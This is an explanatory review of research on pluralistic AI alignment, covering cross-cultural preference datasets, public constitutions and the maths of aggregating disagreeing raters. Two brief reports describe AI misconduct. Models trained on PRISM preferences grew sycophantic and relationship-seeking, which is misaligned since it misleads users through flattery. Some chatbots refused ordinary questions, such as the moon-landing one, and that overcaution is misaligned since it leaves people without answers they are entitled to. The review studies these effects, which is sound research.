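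Findings that depend on a single number or a close ranking are the most vulnerable to this challenge. Elle's main experiments used one question format, and a different format could change which group matched best. Skywork's 51% is uninformative for a different reason, since it averages biases that point in opposite directions. Those separate biases seem more robust. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt, every measurable tendency on gender, occupation and race kept its direction.

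Comparisons that use the same wording are also safer. GPT models completed the same questionnaire for Nigeria and the United States, so a general tendency to give high ratings would have raised both estimates. That tendency could explain why the models overestimated care, but not why they overestimated moral concern in one country and underestimated it in the other.

The secular lean does not depend on labels such as "(A)" or on a habit of saying "no", because the six models chose between full answers in many styles. It could still depend on GPT-4o, which wrote all the answers, and on English, the only language in the test. All six models preferred style over values, and they still did so with the shorter profiles.

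The finding that models' values are closer to those of Western countries has the broadest support. It appears in Tao and colleagues' comparison, in the moral questionnaire and in Vicario and colleagues' multilingual test. These studies used different questions, so accidents of wording are unlikely to have favoured the West each time. It is less certain how far the pattern extends to current models. The GPT models that Zewail and Figueroa tested date from 2024 or earlier, and they write that it is unclear whether newer models, or models trained in languages other than English, make the same errors. Even the newest models that Ghate and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues tested came out in 2025.

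## What has been learned from collecting preferences in many countries?

Chatbots may favour Western values partly because too few kinds of people have judged their answers. Several research teams have tried to correct this by recruiting a wider range of people. Their results depend as much on the answers people were offered as on who those people were.

Some of the earlier work was about safety. For DICES, a 2023 dataset, several people rated the same chatbot conversations, and the researchers recorded the raters' demographics. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, commend the team's care in recruiting a wide range of people. Such data can show whether one group accepts an answer that another finds unsafe. But a safety rating reveals little about which of two acceptable answers a person would prefer.

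### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the first large collection of general preferences from many countries. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. All spoke English and worked through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Britain and the United States each supplied 300 people, roughly matched to the national census by age, sex and ethnicity. The other 900 came from 33 separate national studies, sized to give each region of the world a similar share.

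Participants first described their values and how they thought an AI system should behave. They then held up to six conversations with chatbots, two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 chatbots answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

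People's backgrounds partly predicted what they talked about. For example, Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region. Kirk and colleagues also found that people who asked nearly the same question preferred different answers. One such question was whether God exists, which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked.

The team also ranked the 21 chatbots by how often each beat the others. Counting only African participants moved Mistral-7b up seven places, and counting only Asian participants moved Llama-7b down seven. It is hard to tell how much of this is cultural, because the ranking also varied a lot between random samples of 100 people and changed with the type of conversation. Participants marked chatbots down for refusing to answer, so a chatbot could do badly in a region because it refused the questions people there asked.

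In a further analysis, Kirk and colleagues let small groups pick one chatbot for everyone. When a group contained only people of one kind, other people tended to get a chatbot they liked less. Compared with a representative hundred Americans, a hundred white Americans chose a chatbot that the whole population liked at least as much but that non-white Americans liked less. No chatbot suited everyone. Even the most popular one among Americans would be a person's favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others picked at random.

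### Training a model on PRISM

PRISM compared existing chatbots, so it didn't show what would happen to a model trained on the preferences. Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, to find out. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- a small Llama chatbot as Meta had released it
- the same chatbot, trained further on everyone's PRISM preferences together
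- a version that also learned a separate adjustment for each participant
- a Llama chatbot with a description of the participant in its instructions.

People preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two. The version with individual adjustments was only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's preferences together.

This is encouraging for diverse feedback, but the experiment had no model trained on the same amount of feedback from a single country, so the improvement could have come from having more feedback of any kind. Training also made the models wordier, more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) and more likely to try to form a relationship with the user. People reward these traits in short conversations, though Kirk and colleagues worry about their long-term effects. A model could become more popular in 52 countries by flattering people, without learning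 anything about their values.

The small benefit from individual adjustments has several possible explanations. People who want different things often ask different questions, so a model trained on everyone's preferences can learn to suit its answer to the question. People might also agree more than expected, or the answers in PRISM might have been too similar to show what each person values.

The team also had GPT-4o play each participant in a copy of the experiment. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted individual judgements poorly and were much more alike than the real participants. Developers can't yet rely on simulations instead of real people to learn how people disagree.

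### When both answers hold the same value

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an example of how similar answers can prevent a diverse group of raters from expressing their different preferences. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one.

Suppose the chatbot offers two replies. Reply A says briefly that healing takes time, and reply B recommends a counsellor at some length. A religious rater and a secular rater might both choose A because it is shorter. Even if the developer added religious raters from fifty more countries, the preference data would still contain nothing about faith, because neither reply mentions it.

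The Bradley–Terry model shows why, since it uses only the difference between two rewards. We can split each reward into a part for the value the answer expresses and a part for everything else, here called style:

reward of A − reward of B = (value of A + style of A) − (value of B + style of B)

If both replies are secular, their value parts are equal and cancel out. Suppose A scores 2 for style and B scores 1. The formula predicts that raters choose A 73% of the time whether being secular is worth 5 points or −5, so no number of such choices can show which is right. If reply B instead said "may your faith bring you strength", the two raters would probably disagree, and their choices would contain information about values.

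### How alike are chatbots' answers?

To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited samples that were nationally representative by age, sex, education and region. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips or help with a speech, and chose among four short answers. Two answers took opposite sides on some value, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

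Most of the prompts used the two axes of the World Values Survey map, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression values. Participants in every country were spread widely across both axes, with most near the middle. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 chatbots and had GPT-4o judge where their answers fell on the map. In English, nearly all the chatbots' scores were in the secular and self-expression quarter, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range the chatbots covered.

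The 41% leaves out every case in which a participant chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random picking. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular or towards self-expression, which gave participants two answers on that side and only one on the other. When the team included these choices, preferences moved towards self-expression, but a substantial group in each country still leaned towards survival values, and preferences between traditional and secular answers remained balanced. The mismatch therefore seems real, but the 41% probably understates how many people are content with the usual answers. Indians may have chosen the default less often because their values differ, but translation may also have made it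 less appealing.

### Asking for contrasting answers

Developers usually produce candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt, drawing each answer independently. If a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, four draws will include at least one only about 15% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found that same average for traditional values across the 21 chatbots, and 30% for survival values. Raising the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, did not reliably help, because a chatbot can vary its words a great deal while expressing the same values.

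One way to get more varied answers is negatively correlated sampling, in which the presence of one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The developer only has to change the prompt, asking one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values". The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Although the prompt names no particular values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%.

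Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn more from such sets. They paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three kinds of candidate answers. GPT-4o stood in for a rater who always favors the same value, picking, for example, the most traditional answer in each set. They trained Llama chatbots on these choices and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of the original chatbots. The table gives the results for the smaller Llama with direct training on the choices, where a score of 50% means no change.

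| Value the rater wants | One model, independent answers | PRISM's answers from 21 models | One model, contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

PRISM's original answers came from 21 different models, but even a perfectly consistent rater could teach the model little about tradition from them. This supports, but does not prove, the idea that individual adjustments brought little benefit in PRISM-X because the answers were similar. Contrasting answers helped with almost every method. One exception was giving the small Llama ten examples in its prompt instead of training it. This did not move it towards survival values with any of the three kinds of answers.

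The experiment shows what can be learned from the candidate answers, but real raters are less consistent than GPT-4o and care about more than one value. The contrasts between answers also depend on how the model represents diverse values. For example, if its traditional answer understates how much Moroccans care about purity, few Moroccans might recognise the answer as theirs. Raters could reject it for that reason, and training would then wrongly treat their choice as a rejection of tradition.

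### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters. Of the raters, 1,192 came from India, 703 from Brazil, 672 from the United States, 531 from Italy and 505 from France. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which gives researchers a better chance of learning what one person consistently wants. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can also see how people disagree about the same answers.

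The team told raters to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. To catch careless raters, it used comparisons in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt. One prompt asked for a school science essay, and the irrelevant answers were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. A rater with unusual values can easily pass this test, but might not pass one like OpenAI's, which measured agreement with OpenAI's own researchers. The team also checked raters' written reasons for their choices, and removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed its quality checks.

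The dataset has a gap on topics where people are likely to disagree strongly. The team had Llama write the shared prompts and excluded politics, health, human rights and some other topics from them. Raters could raise these topics in their own prompts, but usually nobody else judged the same answers.

Community Alignment shows that a company can collect contrasting preferences on a large scale, but not yet that a chatbot trained on them serves people better. Zhang and colleagues expect later work with the dataset to provide the most meaningful test of their method.

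### American and German raters

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how human ratings affect the models trained on them. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety training, so some of its answers were offensive. Each person rated five answers on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. Around three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases.

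Ali and colleagues found that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages refer to the modeled odds of a higher rating, not shares of the five-point scale. Their analysis also included country, but the differences they highlight are all by sex, age, politics and ethnicity.

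Researchers trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings wrote answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those from models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on ratings from liberals or white participants scored almost five points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on ratings from conservatives or Black participants.

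Who gives the feedback therefore affects the trained model, at least a little. But this doesn't show that white raters teach emotional awareness better. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, it applied a single standard. Black participants had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers, so they may understand the term differently, and a model that learned their understanding could score lower as a result.

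The way the team processed the ratings made a larger difference. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's measure, compared with 0.198 for simple yes-or-no ratings. The yes-or-no version also dropped every neutral rating, so it had less data as well as less detail. The treatment of disagreement mattered even more:

| What the team kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
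| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Some of this is again due to the amount of data, because requiring full agreement discards most of it. But that can't explain why averaging did so much better than taking the first person's rating, since both leave one rating per answer. If one of three people finds an answer very toxic, the average still reflects that rating, while a majority vote can hide it. Xu and colleagues cite evidence that such disagreement is mostly genuine. In two well-known preference datasets, raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and mistakes explained fewer than a quarter of these cases.

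The result concerns toxicity, which nearly everyone wants less of. It doesn't show that keeping every rating helps when one group wants more of something and another wants less.

### Whom the panels leave out

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should recruit raters the way pollsters recruit survey samples, by deciding which population the raters should represent and then setting quotas for its groups. Zhang and colleagues tried to do this for Community Alignment and found it difficult. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Education was the hardest to balance. About four in five Indian raters had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. After a second round of recruitment, the team could select a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matched its targets for age, sex and ethnicity, but not for education.

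Pollsters often correct such imbalances by weighting. If women are 30% of a sample but should be 50%, each woman's answers are multiplied by about 1.7 and each man's by about 0.7. But weighting can't make up for people who are missing altogether. PRISM admitted only English speakers. Community Alignment collected most of its comparisons in other languages but required some English, because the instructions were in English and staff had to read raters' explanations to check them. Brazilians who speak only Portuguese could not take part, and they may differ from Brazilians who know English in age, education and contact with American culture.

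Small national samples are another limit. Outside Britain and the United States, PRISM averaged about 27 people per national study. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. With 300 people it would be about 6 points, and with the 3,000 in Zhang and colleagues' survey about 2. PRISM can therefore support claims about its participants as a whole, and some about Britain and the United States, but hardly any about Kenya or Peru. These margins also exclude any bias from relying on people who do paid tasks online.

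### Is a country a culture?

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn against equating country or language with culture, since countries contain many communities and some communities cross borders. Indian raters for the Community Alignment dataset were assigned to Hindi or English, whichever they knew better. About a quarter of them were Dravidian, but Dravidian languages such as Tamil and Telugu were not available.

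In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the two axes of the World Values Survey map explained little of the difference between countries, even though researchers had derived those axes by looking for what separates people around the world. People within each country differed widely. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompts were about everyday matters such as travel and toasts, while the World Values Survey asks about God, abortion and national pride. If they are right, recruiting in more countries would do little for a chatbot's travel advice but could matter for its answers about abortion. Their survey covered only five countries, so it could also have missed differences that a wider sample would show.

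A model can match a country's average while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one of which favours an option by 80% to 20% while the other rejects it by the same margin. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still predict the overall 50%, but be off by 60 points for each group. Researchers can detect such errors only if they record more than nationality and have enough people in each group to compare. Dividing PRISM's 27 people per country by sex and religion would leave a handful in each group, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between covering more countries and learning how people within each one disagree.

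## What happened when the public was asked to write the rules?

A comparison of two answers shows which one a rater preferred, but not why. Developers can instead ask people what a good answer should do. Some projects collect principles that apply to every conversation, such as "AI should be respectful", and others collect criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. An AI grader can then apply these statements in training, or the developer can use them to revise its model specification.

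People who write rules can ask for answers that a chatbot hasn't produced. A religious rater who is shown only secular replies, for example, can write that the chatbot should ask a grieving person about their faith. The hard part is combining thousands of such statements and deciding what they mean in a particular case.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that looks for ways to involve the public in decisions about AI, to train a language model on principles that the public wrote together. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first such model that they know of.

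A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The team supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could write one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

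Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and statements the model could not follow, leaving 275. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the chatbot had no way to report anything.

Software then grouped the participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups. The team scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

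score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

This score, called group-aware consensus, makes it hard for a large group to outvote a small one. Suppose group A contains 70% of the participants. A statement with 99% support in group A and 60% in group B has 87% support overall, but its score is only 0.59.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 ideas too. This kept the two constitutions comparable and reduced the risk that training would fail. The resulting cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement needed support from at least 72% of each group, or about 85% of each if the groups supported it equally.

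The same cut-off would be far stricter in a worldwide project. With ten opinion groups, a statement would need about 97% support in each. A rule that an assistant should encourage people to consult their parents before a big decision could be popular in nine groups and still fail because of the tenth. A global project could lower the cut-off, but as long as it multiplies support across groups, it will favour rules that cultures disagree about least.

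### What the public's rules changed

The team merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and another on its standard one, keeping everything else the same.

About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis than Anthropic's on objectivity, balanced information and making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. It also more often described what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

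The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. People who talked to both found them about equally helpful, and rated the standard model slightly better on harmlessness. The clearest difference was on a test of stereotyping, made up of questions that the model doesn't have enough information to answer, such as which of two men, one old and one young, is bad with computers. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories, including nationality, religion and race. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, as the emphasis on accessibility would suggest. But the team trained only one model on each constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

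On political questions, the public model's answers were two or three percentage points less like Americans' own opinions, across the range from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. The Americans in the study had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their views. Comparing a chatbot's survey answers with a country's opinions can therefore be a poor test of whether it behaves as people there want.

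The public model engaged with some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

### Who decides what a rule means?

An AI grader still has to interpret these rules during training. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) argues that applying a vague principle can itself be a moral judgement, and that this shifts power over the norms away from the public. People may also vote for the same rule with different applications in mind. Suppose two people vote for a rule that the AI should be respectful, and an adult child then asks it whether to take a job far from an ageing parent. One voter may think it respectful to leave the decision to the child, while the other may think this disrespectful to the parent.

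Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and had no direct way to measure how well it followed any of them.

More precise rules would leave less to the grader's judgment. But *Chain of Alignment* points out that when people vote on a precise rule, they have to predict its effects as well as say what they want. Someone could reject a rule because she wrongly expects it to produce answers she would dislike.

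*Beyond Preferences* (2026) proposes building a constitution partly from the reasons people give when they choose one answer over another. Software summarises the reasons as candidate principles and keeps those that best predict people's choices. The method also uses people's general statements about their values, selecting principles that are close in meaning to many of them. This similarity is a rough measure of consensus, so an unusual value would have little chance of being included, much as in Polis.

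### What OpenAI's grants taught

In 2023, OpenAI also funded ten teams, with members from 12 countries, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that most of the teams struggled to recruit people with little access to digital technology. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to be more enthusiastic about how AI models behave. An online consultation could therefore overstate how satisfied the public is.

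A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, reached people through online and in-person focus groups, but speech recognition tools had trouble transcribing Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. If a project relies on automatic transcripts, people who speak languages the tools handle well will have more influence on its results.

Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single round of voting may not capture lasting values. One team looked for policies with support across political divisions. All the guidelines it produced with American participants, including on vaccine information, had the support of over 72% of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Yet in each session, a small group felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, and majority votes led to outcomes this group strongly opposed.

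### A survey in 19 countries

After the grants, OpenAI formed a team to bring public input into its models, and in August 2025 it published *Collective alignment*. The study had about 1,000 participants in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. About a third lived in the United States. Everyone had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

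Without reading OpenAI's Model Spec, participants each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI designed three of the four answers to reflect different opinions about how to respond.

OpenAI then gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and asked it to rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

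OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked them against participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to accept.

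One accepted change concerned political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, the old rule allowed persuasive political content if it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new rule allows content for a broad audience on the same condition, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. This clarifies an existing permission without changing much about what the model may do.

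OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that were more ambitious. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI had already intended to do but postponed until it had better safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

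OpenAI had a reasonable argument about political targeting. A participant who judges one tailored leaflet may find it harmless, and nothing in the task would prompt her to consider the effect of sending a million of them. But the example also shows that the public's role was limited, because OpenAI decided how much weight to give the evidence participants supplied about what they wanted.

### What 80% agreement can show

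The 80% figure shows that GPT-5 Thinking, when given the Model Spec, could often predict what people preferred. It is weaker evidence that people endorse the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training used data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

If the model would have agreed with participants 77% of the time without the Model Spec, the document raised agreement by only three points, to 80%. Researchers could test the document's effect by having the model rank the answers with no specification, or with one whose rules most people would reject. If agreement stayed near 80%, the model's earlier training would explain most of it.

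The average could also hide large differences between countries. If Americans agreed with the ranker 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the overall figure would still be 80%. If one country's participants made up 3% of the total and agreed only half the time, they would lower the average by less than one point.

OpenAI also chose the prompts, and a different set could have produced a higher or lower figure. It did not show the final proposals to participants, so it could not be sure it had understood them correctly.

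### Criteria written by the crowd

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released the criteria from this study as a dataset, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the answer should meet the criterion, and a negative one that it should not. Participants could also add their own criteria. After the team removed unclear and irrelevant entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

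The dataset has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, about 15 per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. For CoVal-core, language models and human reviewers merged similar criteria and kept up to four highly rated ones that did not conflict with each other.

An answer's score on the full version adds up the criteria it meets:

score = sum of (average rating × fourth root of the number of raters) ÷ highest possible total

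The fourth root gives popular criteria only a little extra weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 12 to the sum. If one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, it contributes 10. Many criteria had only one rater because participants never saw each other's criteria. The full version can therefore preserve a strongly held minority view, but it can also give one person's odd request almost as much weight as a view shared by 16 others. On the core version, the score is the share of the criteria that the answer meets.

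To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues wrote new answers to 140 of the prompts and asked 982 people to rank them. Of these, 685 had taken part before and 297 were new, from 31 countries. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores better predicted the combined ranking of everyone who judged a prompt, getting about three quarters of the pairs right. Individuals are harder to predict because they disagree with one another.

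The core version did as well as the full one in this test, but the discarded criteria may still be important. A combined ranking mostly reflects common preferences, so a score gains little from also representing unusual ones. The new answers were also rewrites of the answer the original participants had liked best, so they may have left out approaches that only a minority wanted.

The CoVal scores are another reason for caution about the 80% figure. On the answers from the original study, CoVal-full matched participants' combined ranking on 61% of pairs, and CoVal-core on 58%. It would be surprising if OpenAI's general rules predicted people's choices much better than criteria that the same people had rated for each prompt. The comparison is rough, because the two studies measured agreement differently and the CoVal formula is simple. But we would expect such a gap if the model that ranked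 answers under the Model Spec also relied on what it had learned about people's tastes.

### Polygyny in rural Senegal

One prompt in the dataset asks about the "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal", polygyny being the marriage of one man to several women. Participants' criteria pulled in different directions:

| Criterion in the full version | Core version |
|---|---|
| Be neutral and respectful, without praise or condemnation | Kept |
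| Present economic advantages that can be verified | Kept |
| Assess benefits and harms for gender equality | Kept in a shorter form |
| Use simple analogies, such as comparing the family to a small enterprise | Kept |
| Avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it | Dropped |
| Include Islamic context that explains why people practise and accept polygyny | Dropped |
| Point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | No separate criterion |

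No answer can both include Islamic context and avoid religious commentary. The core version drops both criteria, but it still requires the answer to mention gender equality, which the user did not ask about.

An answer that explained the economics neutrally, used an analogy and described the Islamic context would meet three of the four core criteria and score 75%. Replacing the religious context with a sentence about gender equality would raise the score to 100%. Many people would consider that a better answer, and whether a system should endorse contested practices is a separate moral question. But the higher score depends on which criteria were kept, and a user who saw only the four core criteria would not know that participants had disagreed. Few participants probably knew rural Senegal first-hand.

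In another example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under one core criterion, the answer should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The parent might believe the opposite for religious reasons. Hitzig and colleagues warn that CoVal-core often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

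Written criteria at least make such assumptions visible. For the same prompt, GPT-5's thinking version met all four core criteria and its chat version met two. The chat version neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor supplied a short script. Hitzig and colleagues call both requirements potentially culturally loaded and suggest removing such criteria to see whether the ranking changes. The thinking version still wins three to two if only the criterion about love is removed, but the two versions tie if both are removed. A reward model that gives only a single number would not allow this kind of check.

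### Discussion before judgement

In these studies, people voted or ranked answers on their own. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, instead brought people together to discuss what language models had written. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) reports that they held focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions can bring out norms that people had not put into words, and the context behind them. For a prompt like the one about polygyny, a group could explain when religious context is useful and when it sounds like an excuse, which is hard to express as a rating from −10 to 10.

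Discussion takes time, so it usually involves fewer people than a survey, and a confident speaker can sway the group. *STELA* was also limited to one country. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* applies a similar approach to healthcare chatbots. Community members supply the data and, together with subject experts, help decide what counts as a good answer.

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to make deliberation global through its Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and are asked for their reasons through an AI-assisted interface. The project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while its *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds and over 10,000 participants in 2025. The project found that concern about fairness and misinformation was widespread across cultures, and that people strongly wanted transparency,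 explanations and ways to challenge decisions.

These shared concerns are useful to a developer but quite general. People in two countries could both want fairness but disagree about whether it is fair for an employer to favour a relative. The project's method of combining answers also looks for positions that different groups can support, though it aims to record minority concerns too.

Public input can influence AI without becoming a training rule. Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, describes using the Global Dialogues data to test how well language models predict the answers of particular groups. Developers who want to use a model in place of Kenyan or Brazilian raters could then check its predictions against the answers Kenyans and Brazilians gave.

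### Who made the final decision?

OpenAI kept control of the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that anyone at the company can propose changes and that a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. It credits public feedback with many changes, but does not attribute any to people in a particular country or region.

The 2025 study was not designed to produce such a change, because OpenAI focused on preferences shared across all participants. A view common only in Kenya or India would have had little chance of becoming a proposal. OpenAI also says the public is less likely to change a rule the higher the rule ranks in the Model Spec's order of authority. Safety rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override are at the top. Public input therefore has the best chance of changing the defaults lower down, such as tone, which users can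 already change for themselves.

A developer has good reasons to keep a veto. It may be legally responsible for what its model does, and a thousand participants have no authority to decide for the rest of the world. Some rules also prevent harms that a person judging a single answer could not foresee. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the outcome, and it decides which objections are serious. It could reduce this conflict of interest by stating before a consultation which rules are open to change and how much support a change would need, and by having an outside body review its refusals.

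Groups can also avoid a company's veto over their rules by training a model themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a framework that lets any group write a constitution for an open-source model. However, the group still starts from a base model whose training text someone else chose.

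## What happens when people who disagree are given one reward function?

Suppose a developer recruits raters from fifty countries, lets them judge freely and keeps every choice they make. One prompt comes from an adult child with a job offer far from an ageing parent. Answer A says to take the job, and answer B says to talk to the parent before deciding. If 70% of the raters prefer A, the rewards that best fit their choices under the Bradley–Terry model differ by:

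reward of A − reward of B = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

These rewards predict the split exactly. What users see also depends on β, which sets how hard training pushes the chatbot towards high rewards. If the base model gives the two answers equally often, the formula for the trained model produces these results:

| β | Chatbot gives A | Chatbot gives B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
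| 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 1.4% |

At β = 5, the views of 30% of a diverse sample almost disappear from the chatbot's answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call this narrowing "preference collapse" in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

With a low β, the model still sometimes gives the minority's answer, but not specifically to the people who want it. At β = 1, every user has a 30% chance of getting B, whatever their own view.

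### A third answer can change the winner

With more than two answers, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose answer C says to stay with the parent, and 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, while 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each answer to each of the others.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: take the job | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
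| B: talk first | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C: stay | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by these totals when it combines choices from people who differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't include. The method is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. B therefore gets the highest reward, although most people put A first. If the developer removes C, A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

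This happens because training adjusts the rewards until each answer's predicted average success against the others equals its actual average success. An answer with a higher reward has higher predicted success, so the rewards must be in the same order as the answers' actual average success. Here the fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. They predict that 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% do, because no single set of rewards fits all three comparisons.

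The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Real reward models only approximate these conditions.

B's victory is defensible because nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours broadly accepted answers over those backed by a narrower majority. Critics object that this rewards bland answers. A chatbot for many cultures might learn to say that both family and career matter, which most people would accept but few would find useful.

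The influence of C is harder to defend. A model usually writes the candidate answers, and nobody chooses them to make the vote fair. Even if C were just a clumsy rewording of B that everyone ranked right below B, the rankings would be the same and B would still win. Asking a model for contrasting answers brings minority views into the data, but it too changes which answers each one is compared with.

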